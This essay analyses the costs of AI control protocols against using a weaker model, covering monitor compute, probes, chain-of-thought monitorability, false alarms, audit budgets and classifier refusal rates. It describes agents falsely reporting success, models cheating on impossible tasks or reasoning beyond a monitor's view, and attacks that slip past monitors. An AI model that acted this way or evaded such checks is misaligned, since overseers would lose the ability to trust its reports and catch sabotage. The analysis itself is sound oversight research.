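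A model can help double the pace of research and still be unable to build its own successor. METR found that people at Anthropic remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests of public models, which also show a weakness in judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. The evidence therefore indicates that public models still cannot build their successors, but it is less clear for the unreleased models behind much of the acceleration that METR measured.

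### How far apart stronger and weaker models are

METR's time horizons give a first measure of the loss. The essay lists a time horizon of about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, and 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview, which was near the limit of what METR could measure at the time.

| What the model must be too weak to do | Approximate cut-off | Time horizon near the cut-off | Mythos Preview's horizon relative to it |
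|---|---|---|---|
| Write a simple search or training program | Weaker than Opus 3 | Under 4 minutes | More than 240 times as long |
| Match a skilled person at speeding up training code | Older than Opus 4, such as Sonnet 3.7 | About 1.5 hours | At least 11 times as long |
| Invent a useful training technique alone | Fable 5 still qualifies | Not needed | Little or no loss |
| Build a frontier successor with little help | Mythos 5 still qualifies | Not needed | No loss |

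Where the developer draws the line can therefore matter more than anything else in the comparison. If the developer only has to rule out a frontier successor, the "weaker" model can be the best public one. The capability gap is then zero and the break-even point is 100%, so any safeguard that reduced usefulness would make the deployment worse at equal risk. But the developer has to accept that such a model may be able to write a smaller optimizer or help people train a larger one. A model that cannot write any optimizer will fail at most programming work. If such a model completed 10% of the tasks in the illustrative deployment at the weaker model's price, it would bring in $450,000 a month after costs, and any protocol that kept more than 12% of the capable model's value would beat it.

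A model with a time horizon of an hour and a half can still do most ten-minute jobs, so a horizon that is 11 times shorter does not make a model 11 times less valuable. Anthropic's Economic Index report, which studies how people use Claude, finds that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. The loss from using a weaker model should therefore come mostly from long tasks, and a developer can estimate it by sorting past tasks by length.

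The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can still separate models after they have mastered any single test. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos 5 scores 161.29 and Mythos Preview scores 158.91. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 is 157.32 to 165.39, which includes Mythos Preview's score, so the index can't reliably separate the two models.

Its points have no natural unit, but one can convert them into time by finding how long the best models took to gain the same number of points. *Over eight months of progress in two* does this for Mythos Preview and concludes that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. When progress is faster, a model of a given age is further behind. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, a 12-month-old model is as far behind as a 23-month-old model would have been before the acceleration.

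The gap between weaker and stronger models can look large or small on the same test. On a difficult test of compilers, which turn source code into something a machine can run, Opus 4.7 passed 70.4% of the complex cases and Mythos 5 passed 85.3%. The success rate on Anthropic staff's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, compared with the 30-point gap in the illustrative deployment. However, another Claude model judged those sessions, and the mix of tasks can change from month to month.

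In ordinary conversation the differences are much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and that of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had 1,424. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, a lead of d points means an expected score of

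1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

which for d = 79 is about 61%. People would therefore still have preferred the lower-rated model's answer in roughly two comparisons out of five. A developer whose customers mostly want short answers may lose little by choosing it, although Arena's voters can only judge what they are able to notice in an answer.

### Why benchmark points are not money

None of these scales measures what customers would pay. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that capability benchmarks may not reflect real-world automation or its wider consequences. Benchmarks mostly use clearly defined tasks with answers a computer can check, so a model can double its score without doubling the number of jobs it finishes.

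OpenAI's internal data show how far agents' performance on real work can fall short of benchmark results. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae notes OpenAI's caution that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. Even for the shorter tasks, the estimated rate was still under half, while METR's benchmark put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more in the spring. The comparison is rough because the models and companies differ. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the difference between benchmark horizons and real work is large and growing. If he is right, a developer who estimates the capability gap from METR's horizons will overstate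 it.

Anthropic's figures for finished work are also smaller when the measure is closer to a final result. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would with no AI, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. By the autumn, users of its best internal model were reporting a figure of about 12 times, according to The Indian Express. But METR found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing only 1.9 times as fast as before.

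Part of the explanation may be Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the essay also cites. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k).

With k = 12 and s = 0.52, the result is about 1.9, so a twelvefold gain on about half the work, with no gain on the rest, would less than double the overall speed. The actual figures measure different things, and the staff estimates may be too high, so this is only an illustration. But it shows why a developer should measure finished projects as well as individual steps. Human code review, for example, has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

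Some users appear to value better models highly. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. That preference implies that the improvement over the 2024 model was worth at least as much to them as an engineer. The answers were hypothetical and came from people who build these models for a living, so they are probably near the upper end of what an ordinary business would give up.

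Revenue is a broader measure because it reflects what customers pay. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. He thinks prices probably understate the models' value because competition from openly available models holds them down. But revenue also rises when more people start using the same model, so these figures don't measure how much a given customer would lose by going back to an older one.

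Stronger models may also do work that nobody would otherwise have started. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. A developer who compares two models only on existing tasks will miss such work. Success rates similarly leave out tasks that users have stopped submitting.

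### Why the loss may be small

Most businesses have many short, routine jobs that older models already do well. The Economic Index report finds that Claude can handle large parts of some occupations, such as data entry. A developer with that kind of work would gain little from a frontier model.

The weaker model's lower price matters more when completed tasks are worth less than the $50 assumed in the illustrative deployment. If a completed task is worth v dollars and the other figures stay the same, the capable model without safeguards yields an average of 0.8v − 2 dollars per task, and the weaker model yields 0.5v − 0.5. These are equal at v = 5, so the weaker model is the better choice for tasks worth less than $5, even before counting the cost of safeguards.

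Cheap models can also retry tasks they fail. Suppose the weaker model gets a second attempt, a free test shows whether each attempt succeeded, and every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. The model would complete 75% of the tasks and bring in about $3.68 million a month, nearly as much as the capable model's $3.80 million. With a third attempt it would bring in $4.29 million, more than the capable model does with only one attempt.

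Real failures are rarely independent, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. If the weaker model always completes 40% of the tasks, never completes another 40% and has an even chance on the remaining 20%, it still completes 50% on the first attempt. A second attempt raises this only to 55%, and further attempts can't raise it above 60%. With two attempts the break-even point is about 70%, compared with 64.5% in the original example. The capable model could also use repeated attempts, which would widen the gap again.

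The Opus 4.8 result is a real case where repetition would help. Its best attempts at the training code were close to Opus 4.7's best, so a user who ran it many times and kept the fastest version would recover much of the gap between the two models' averages. This works because a computer can time the code and check that it is correct. There is no such test for choosing a research direction, so someone would have to read every attempt.

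Better tools and more information can also narrow the gap, but their effect depends on the model's judgment. In a biology prediction test in the system card, earlier Claude models did well with suitable tools but worse when Anthropic also gave them potentially misleading training data, while Mythos 5 stayed accurate. In InnovationEval, even models that had the human paper's text or had memorised it did not reach the paper's score. Tools are therefore likely to help a weaker model most when people have already chosen the tool and defined success.

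### What happens as better models arrive

All of these savings shrink if the limit on model capability stays where it is. METR's time horizons have been doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold a year. If that continued from 16 hours, the best models would reach 128 hours in a year, more than three working weeks, while a model held at an hour and a half would stay there. Horizons may be growing more slowly for work that a computer can't check, but they are still growing.

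The loss in money would grow more slowly than the horizons at first. Suppose next year's capable model completed 90% of the tasks in the illustrative deployment at the same price. Its net value would be $4.30 million, and the break-even point would fall from 64.5% to 57%. It could not fall much further on that list of tasks, because only 10% of them would be left to complete.

The larger loss would come from new work. If the developer could also assign 1,000 long projects a month, each worth $2,000 after costs when it succeeded, and the capable model completed half of them, the developer would earn another $1 million a month. A weaker model that could do none of these projects would deliver the same value as before, but that would now be only 46% of the capable model's value.

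A developer could avoid falling ever further behind by always deploying a model that is, say, a year old. The deployed models would keep improving, but sooner or later they would reach the abilities that made their successors too dangerous to use. The developer would then have to stop upgrading or stop relying on weakness for safety. Stopping in time requires a test that can still show whether a model has those abilities, and Anthropic's own tests have started to fail at this. Mythos 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but one of the research tasks that Anthropic once used to rule out dangerous ability, so the company no longer relies on them.

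Methods that make a weaker model more useful can also make it capable enough to be dangerous. If a model had a 2% chance of producing a dangerous optimizer on each attempt, 100 independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 87%. Repetition works best where a computer can recognise success, as it can when the goal is faster training code. Anthropic's supervision experiment used many agents that shared their findings, so a test of one agent working alone could have underestimated what the group could do.

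A developer who gives a weak model more attempts, better software or a team of copies has to test the combined system, and repeat the test when the tools improve. If the system can build an optimizer, the developer has to remove some of the tools and lose the usefulness they added.

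## What it costs to run the monitors

A control protocol imposes burdens on every task, including the great majority that trigger no alarm. Monitors use computing power, add delay, and need records that some customers would rather nobody kept. Many protocols also cut the capable model off from certain tools or from the internet. To compare these burdens with the capability gap, a developer has to express them all in dollars per task. In the illustrative deployment, the weaker model is the better choice only if the safeguards together cost more than $13.50 a task.

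### Pricing each cost per task

Computing power is the easiest cost to measure because it appears on a bill. The capable model costs $2 per attempt, so a monitor that costs 10% as much to run adds 20 cents per task. At 100,000 tasks a month, the monitor adds $20,000 to the $200,000 spent on the model itself.

The cost of delay is the waiting time multiplied by what an hour is worth to whoever is waiting. At $60 an hour, a three-second delay costs 5 cents. An agent, meaning a model that does a job through a series of actions, may be delayed before every action. If it takes 20 actions and the monitor holds each one for three seconds, the delay adds a minute to the task and costs $1, five times as much as the monitor's computing power. The developer can avoid most of this cost by holding only the actions that are hard to undo. Delay costs nothing when nobody is waiting, as with overnight jobs,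 and the illustrative deployment assumes jobs of that kind.

Chat users notice even short waits, so the filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) scores an answer while the model is still writing it and cuts the answer off if the score gets too high. This works less well for an agent's commands. A command can do damage as soon as it runs, so the monitor has to finish checking it first.

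Records are cheap to store. A transcript of 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) takes up about 20 kilobytes, so a month's 100,000 transcripts would take up about 2 gigabytes. The larger cost is losing customers whose contracts or privacy rules forbid storage. A task in the illustrative deployment is worth an average of $38 after costs. If such customers withdrew 1% of the tasks, the developer would lose $38,000 a month, or 38 cents for each task originally submitted, which is almost twice the computing cost of the monitor.

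For a blocked tool, the loss per task is the share of tasks that need the tool, times the drop in success on those tasks, times the value of a completed task. If 4% of tasks need the internet, and the capable model completes 80% of them with it and none without it, the loss is 0.04 × 0.8 × $50, or $1.60 a task, which is eight times the cost of the monitor. In Lim's simulation, restricting the assistant's tools reduced its successes by more than a quarter. The illustrative deployment leaves out both lost customers and blocked tools, which again favours the control protocol.

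Some developers block a topic instead of a tool. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to secretly worsen the model's answers to prompts that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. A developer worried about optimizers might want a similar restriction. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics objected that the secrecy would keep academic researchers from testing the model properly. A day after the launch, Anthropic said it would openly send such requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The usefulness lost to an open restriction is also easier to measure, because users can report the requests that should have gone through.

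### Why some monitors cost far more than others

The simplest monitor is a second language model that reads everything the first one does. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, measured the tokens and time this takes. They ran small open models as agents on file-reading and web-research tasks, many of them impossible, and looked for final reports that falsely claimed success. Two outside models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, served as judges. A judge used about 1,200 tokens per task when it saw little more than the final report, and about 5,000 to 5,500 when it saw the full transcript. The average wait was about one to three seconds.

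DeepSeek-V3.2 monitored about as well when it read only the last 30% of the transcript as when it read all of it, and the shorter input used roughly half the tokens. Reading only the end is suited to catching false reports, which come at the end of a task, but it would miss sabotage in an early step.

A small classifier, a model trained only to sort text into harmless and suspicious, costs less per token. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog estimates that using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises running costs by about 25%. The percentage depends on the price of both models, so the same filter would add only 5% to the cost of running a model five times as expensive as Sonnet. But developers can save only so much by shrinking the classifier. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes, and the larger ones caught more attacks at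 the same false-positive rate.

A probe avoids running a second model at all. While a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, and a linear probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight and adds up the results. If ψ is the list of activations at some point in the text, the probe estimates the probability that the text is harmful as

p = σ(w·ψ + b),

where w and b come from training and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The capable model has already computed ψ, so the extra work is about one multiplication and one addition per activation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, work through the case of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. The probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly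 21,000 times as many.

That count leaves out the cost of getting a probe to work. The developer needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model from a vendor usually doesn't have. The developer also has to train a new probe for each new model, which takes labelled examples. When Xu and colleagues left web research out of the training data, the probe for one of their models did no better than chance on web tasks. With a few dozen labelled web examples, it ranked a false report above an honest one 84% of the time. These costs are fixed, so the cost per task falls as the number of tasks grows. A probe that took $60,000 of staff time and served 600,000 tasks before the next model upgrade would add 10 cents a task.

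Developers can also combine a cheap monitor with an expensive one. The cheap first stage checks every task and passes the suspicious ones to the second. If the first stage costs c₁ per task, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share f of the tasks, the average cost is

c₁ + f·c₂.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a version whose first stage used about a third as much compute as its second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. With c₂ = 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. They then replaced the first stage with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of the traffic. This lowers the average to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction they report.

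The first stage can have a high false alarm rate, since a false alarm there only triggers a check by the second stage. The saving disappears if the first stage passes on too much. That could easily happen with a monitor for dangerous optimizers at a company whose ordinary work is machine learning, because much of the harmless code would look suspicious too.

### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

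The best public figures on monitoring costs come from Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get answers a model should refuse to give. The filters check for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are built to stop dangerous users and don't assume the model is hostile, but their computing needs are similar to those of a monitor in a control protocol.

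Sharma and colleagues' 2025 system guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the answer. Both were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The system added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers calculated this figure by applying estimated prices per token to a random sample of queries from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and assumed an efficient set-up that reuses earlier computation.

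In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. An earlier prototype, which used classifiers built from Sonnet and was designed mainly for robustness, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product regardless of what it cost to run.

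Some attackers had got past the 2025 design with answers that looked innocent without the question, so Cunningham and colleagues switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the two together. This cost 50% more than the previous system. The two-stage design then cut the cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4, though much of that saving came from a newer Haiku model and more efficient software. Adding the probe brought the total reduction to a factor of about 40.

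| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Share of production traffic refused | Rough cost per task if the guarded model costs $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | $0.47 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | $0.71 |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% | $0.13 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | $0.02 |

The 3.5% is a share of what the previous filters cost, and those filters cost a fraction of what the guarded model did. If that fraction was the 23.7% from 2025, the new system adds about 0.8% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's announcement, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, gives about 1%. The dollar column in the table uses the same conversion, which is approximate because the "previous generation" in the 2026 tests used a smaller output classifier than the 2025 system did.

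The new refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025. At that rate, 100,000 tasks would lead to 50 refusals. The paper compares this rate with the 0.38% from 2025, a fall of almost 90%, but its own test of the previous generation gives 0.073%, which makes the fall about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two-stage version without a probe. The refusal rate doesn't show whether those refusals were mistakes.

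These results show that monitoring for one narrow kind of content can cost very little, but a monitor in a control protocol may have to follow a long series of actions and judge whether code contains a hidden danger. The 10% in the illustrative deployment is a guess at what this might cost. By the conversion used in the table, running the newer Haiku classifier on everything would add roughly 12% to the guarded model's running cost, so 10% is about the cost of a small classifier with a cheap first stage that filters out very little.

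### What the probe timings leave out

Xu and colleagues also trained a probe to spot false reports, and it did better than both outside judges on all three agent models they tested. Scoring took about 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds per model call, averaged over 10,000 runs. The agents averaged five to seven steps per task, so scoring took about a millisecond per task, compared with one to three seconds for an outside judge.

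The two figures measure different things. Timing for the probe started only after the activations had reached the CPU that did the scoring, so it left out the time the agent took to generate its text, the work of attaching the probe to the model, and the transfer of activations from the GPU. The judges' times covered a complete request to an outside service. The probe is surely much faster, but the ratio of several thousand to one isn't a reliable basis for planning a deployment.

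The probe's timing also leaves out what happens after an alarm. In this system, a high score made the agent stop and check its own work, which can take far longer than the scoring. In a comparison using only impossible tasks, these checks reduced average running time by 26.8% for one model and 17.7% for another, because agents gave up sooner. On a task the agent could have completed, a false alarm would add steps.

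The models had 8 to 14 billion parameters and were not trying to hide anything from the probe. The timings are good evidence that scoring activations takes little compute, but much weaker evidence about how much compute a probe would need to catch deliberate sabotage by a far larger model.

### The monitorability tax

The developer can also spend money to make the capable model easier to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors do much better when they read this reasoning than when they see only actions and answers, and that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor.

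To see how model size matters, OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training used amounts of computing power that differed by up to a factor of 100. It then trained them all to reason on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, tested each one at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared models that solved about the same share of problems. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on this work, define the monitoring score as

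(share of true cases the monitor catches) × (share of other cases it correctly clears).

A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25. The cases include cheating on impossible coding tasks and being swayed by a hint in the question.

OpenAI found that a developer running a large model at low effort could get about the same ability from a smaller model that reasons for longer, and that the smaller model would be easier to monitor. A plausible reason is that a larger model does more computation for every token it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. The smaller model's longer reasoning takes more computing power overall, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax.

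OpenAI also uses the term for a small loss of ability. Suppose the large model solves 70% of problems at $1 each, and the smaller one also solves 70% but costs $1.50 per problem. The tax is then 50 cents per problem. For the same $1.50, the large model could have reasoned for longer and perhaps solved 73%. Measured as lost ability, the tax is then three percentage points.

This direct comparison of model sizes does not support using a weaker model instead of a control protocol. The smaller model is useful here because it matches the larger one's ability. If it also matches the larger model at programming and research, it can build an optimizer just as well, so the developer still needs a control protocol. Replacing the larger model with the smaller one also works only when the larger model is not reasoning very hard, since at full effort there may be no smaller model that can match it.

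The evidence has other limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend. The ability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, which are close to what the models had trained on. OpenAI also did not consider how long users would wait for the extra reasoning. A monitor that reads all of that reasoning has more tokens to process. Some developers can't make the trade because they can't see the full reasoning. Guan and colleagues had to leave out several recent models from Google and Anthropic because outside customers get only a summary of it.

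Developers can also get more reasoning with less compute by asking for it afterwards. OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the replies. This generally improved detection, most of all when the model had reasoned little the first time. A developer could ask such questions only about suspicious tasks, much like the second stage of a two-stage monitor. OpenAI describes the results as preliminary.

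### The monitoring bill in the illustrative deployment

A monitor that costs $20,000 a month reduces the capable model's net value from $3.80 million to $3.78 million. Retained usefulness is then 99.5%, above the break-even point of 64.5%. False alarms, human review and deferral could cost another $1.33 million a month, or $13.30 a task, before the weaker model becomes the better choice.

This conclusion would hold even if the monitor's price were badly underestimated. If the monitor cost as much to run as the capable model, it would use up only $200,000 of the $1.35 million capability gap. A monitorability tax that doubled the capable model's running cost would use up another $200,000. Without that tax, computing costs alone would favour the weaker model only if the monitor cost more than 6.75 times as much to run as the capable model.

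Low-value tasks leave much less room for monitoring costs. Without safeguards, the two models are equally good when a completed task is worth $5. A monitor at 20 cents a task raises this break-even value to about $5.67, and filters at the 2025 price of 47 cents would raise it to about $6.60. On tasks worth $6, the capable model's advantage is only 30 cents, so the 20-cent monitor alone would cancel two-thirds of it.

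## False alarms and the cost of human review

The monitor in the illustrative deployment costs 20 cents a task to run, and people also have to investigate the alarms it raises. Harmful tasks are so rare that almost all of the alarms will be for harmless ones, even if the monitor is good.

### From alarm threshold to review bill

Most monitors give each task a suspicion score and flag every task whose score reaches a threshold set by the developer. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful tasks that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless tasks that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that are harmful.

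Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all tasks that are in fact harmful. Let N be the number of tasks, b the base rate, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. The monitor flags Nbt harmful tasks and N(1 − b)f harmless ones. N cancels, so

precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

Suppose 10 of the 100,000 monthly tasks in the illustrative deployment are harmful, and the monitor catches 80% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 8 harmful tasks and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. Only 8 of about 1,008 flags are correct, a precision of 0.8%.

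If each review takes 20 minutes and a reviewer costs $100 an hour, 1,000 reviews cost about $33,300 a month, or 33 cents for each task submitted and about $4,200 for each harmful task flagged. After paying for the monitor and the reviews, the developer keeps about $3.75 million of the capable model's $3.80 million net value. Retained usefulness is 98.6%, far above the break-even point of 64.5%.

The cost of reviewing false alarms hardly depends on how many tasks are harmful. Even if no tasks were harmful, the monitor would flag about 1,000. If 1,000 tasks were harmful instead of 10, precision would rise to about 45%, but false alarms would fall only from 1,000 to 990.

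Half of the flags in the original example would be real only if the monitor raised no more than 8 false alarms a month, a false-positive rate of 0.008%. The developer may not need a rate nearly that low, because a false alarm costs $33 and a missed optimizer could cost far more. Reviewing 126 tasks to find one harmful one can therefore be worth the money.

### How an audit budget fixes the threshold

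So far the example assumes that the developer can buy unlimited reviews, but real developers have an audit budget, the number or share of tasks that people can review. Two reviewers who each work 160 hours a month can handle 960 flags at 20 minutes each, just under 1% of the tasks.

To turn that budget into a threshold, the developer runs the monitor on tasks known to be harmless, sorts the scores, and picks the lowest threshold that flags no more than the affordable share. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, use this approach to compare 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 synthetic records of AI agents at work. If θ is the threshold and α is the affordable share of harmless tasks, the problem is to

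maximise the true-positive rate at θ, subject to the false-positive rate at θ being at most α.

They set α at 10% and note that the first control evaluation allowed people to review only 2% of the work. Their records concern outsiders who misuse an agent rather than a hostile agent, but reviewers' time is limited in both cases. A developer can set the threshold using only harmless tasks because their flag rate does not depend on how common harm is, which the developer does not know in advance.

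The table shows what a larger budget might achieve. The row with 8 harmful tasks caught describes the illustrative deployment, and the other rows are invented to show a typical pattern.

| Harmful tasks caught, out of 10 | False-positive rate | Harmless tasks reviewed | Cost of those reviews | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 100 | $3,300 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1% | 1,000 | $33,300 | 2 |
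| 9 | 5% | 5,000 | $167,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 20% | 20,000 | $667,000 | 42 |

Raising the number of harmful tasks caught from 5 to 8 costs $10,000 per extra task. The ninth costs about $133,000 and the tenth $500,000. Every row still costs less than the $1.33 million a month left of the capability gap after paying for the monitor's computing. Cost alone would not rule out the last row, but the developer might be unable to find 42 people who can recognise a hidden optimizer in machine-learning code.

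### Why average scores mislead

Accuracy, the share of all tasks that a monitor classifies correctly, is misleading when harm is this rare. A monitor that never flags anything classifies 99,990 of the 100,000 tasks correctly, for an accuracy of 99.99%. The monitor in the example catches 8 of the 10 harmful tasks, but its accuracy is only 99.0% because it also raises 1,000 false alarms.

Many benchmarks report an F1 score, which combines precision P and the true-positive rate t as 2Pt/(P + t). On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks, the example monitor would have a precision of 98.8% and an F1 score of 0.88. In the deployment, the same monitor's F1 score is 0.016, only because the base rate of harmful tasks is lower. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues report the share of harmful records caught within a fixed audit budget instead of F1.

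Another common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful task scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The base rate does not affect it, but it averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag more harmless tasks than any developer could review. If a monitor scores 8 of 100 harmless tasks above every harmful task and the other 92 below, its AUROC is 0.92. But if the developer can review only 5% of harmless tasks, the threshold has to be above the scores of all the harmful tasks, so the monitor catches none of them.

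*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result from a real test. The monitor was a probe that read an agent's activations and predicted whether the agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had planted in its data. Its AUROC was 0.92 on individual attempts. Attempts were then grouped into cases of ten. At a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and therefore labels the test as having too little support. The result cannot show how often probes fail this way, but it does show that a probe with a high AUROC can miss every positive case when few false alarms are allowed. Probes did better in two other tests, where combined monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at the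 5% setting.

A threshold may also produce more alarms in use than it did when the developer chose it. For two other monitors in the planted-instruction test, thresholds intended to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0%. If the illustrative monitor's rate similarly doubled, from 1% to 2%, the reviews would cost about $66,700 a month. Two full-time reviewers would have time to check only 960 of the roughly 2,000 monthly flags.

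Choosing a strict threshold safely takes a fair number of harmless examples. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless tasks. The chance that more than a share α of future harmless tasks will exceed it is at most (1 − α)^m. Keeping that chance down to 5% requires

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α).

The minimum is 59 tasks for a 5% false-positive rate and 299 for the 1% rate in the illustrative deployment. One of Gao's tests, on a web-browsing agent, had only 23 independent harmless examples, too few to certify a threshold even at 10%. Meeting the minimum only limits false alarms, but the monitor may still catch very little.

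The developer also has to know whether a published false-positive rate applies to a whole task or to a single step. If a monitor checks each of an agent's n steps and has a false-positive rate of p per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is

1 − (1 − p)^n

when the steps are independent. With p = 5% and n = 10, this is 40%. In the illustrative deployment, about 40,000 harmless tasks would then need review, at a cost of about $1.34 million a month. That is slightly more than the $1.33 million left of the capability gap, so the weaker model would be the better choice. If the alarms were perfectly correlated, so that the same 5% of tasks set off the monitor at every step, the bill would be only $167,000.

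### Monitors with no affordable threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms only until it reaches the top of the scale. If a monitor scores tasks from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to a share φ of harmless tasks, any threshold that flags anything flags at least that share. When φ is larger than the audit budget α, every such threshold flags more tasks than the developer can audit.

Pramod and colleagues built a monitor that used one model role to read untrusted material and another to give the verdict. On one set of records, it gave about a quarter of the harmless ones the maximum score. A follow-up check attributed most of these false alarms to the reading role's summary, which made the verdict role expect harm. If a quarter of its tasks were flagged, the illustrative deployment would need 25,000 reviews a month, costing about $833,000. Another monitor, which judged the intent of a whole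 conversation instead of the agent's actions, could not achieve a false-positive rate below 63% on planted instructions.

If people can review only 1,000 of 25,000 top-scoring tasks, a random sample will include about 4% of any harmful tasks in that group. A finer scoring scale helps if it separates those tasks. For most of their monitors, Pramod and colleagues average five scores per task. This ranks tasks that get 10 only some of the time below tasks that get 10 every time, but it can't separate tasks that always get 10.

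Refusals can also use up the audit budget. The researchers made records in which an agent receives a harmful request and refuses at the point where it would otherwise have started acting on it. On most of the models they tried, monitors designed to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these records, although the agent had done nothing harmful. If 2% of the tasks in the illustrative deployment contained such a refusal and the monitor flagged 40% of them, reviewers would have 800 more flags to check each month, costing about $26,700.

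A flag on a harmful task may also come too early to help. In one kind of attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. With a 10% budget, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of these attacks. But the first flag came between the agent's first harmful act and its completion of the goal in only 14% to 50% of them. Most of the other first flags came before any harmful act. A reviewer who opens the record at that point may find only harmless preparation, clear the task and not return to it. The true-positive rate therefore overstates how many attacks human review would stop, unless the developer pauses the task or checks it again later.

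### What reviewing costs in practice

The best evidence on large-scale review of AI work comes from software companies, where people check proposed changes to a program, called pull requests, before adding them. These reviewers look for ordinary mistakes and would have to check a weaker model's code too, so only the extra review that comes from distrusting the capable model counts as a cost of the control protocol.

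*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then the total number of changes was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

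The company responded mostly by automating review. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approving roughly twice as many without comment.

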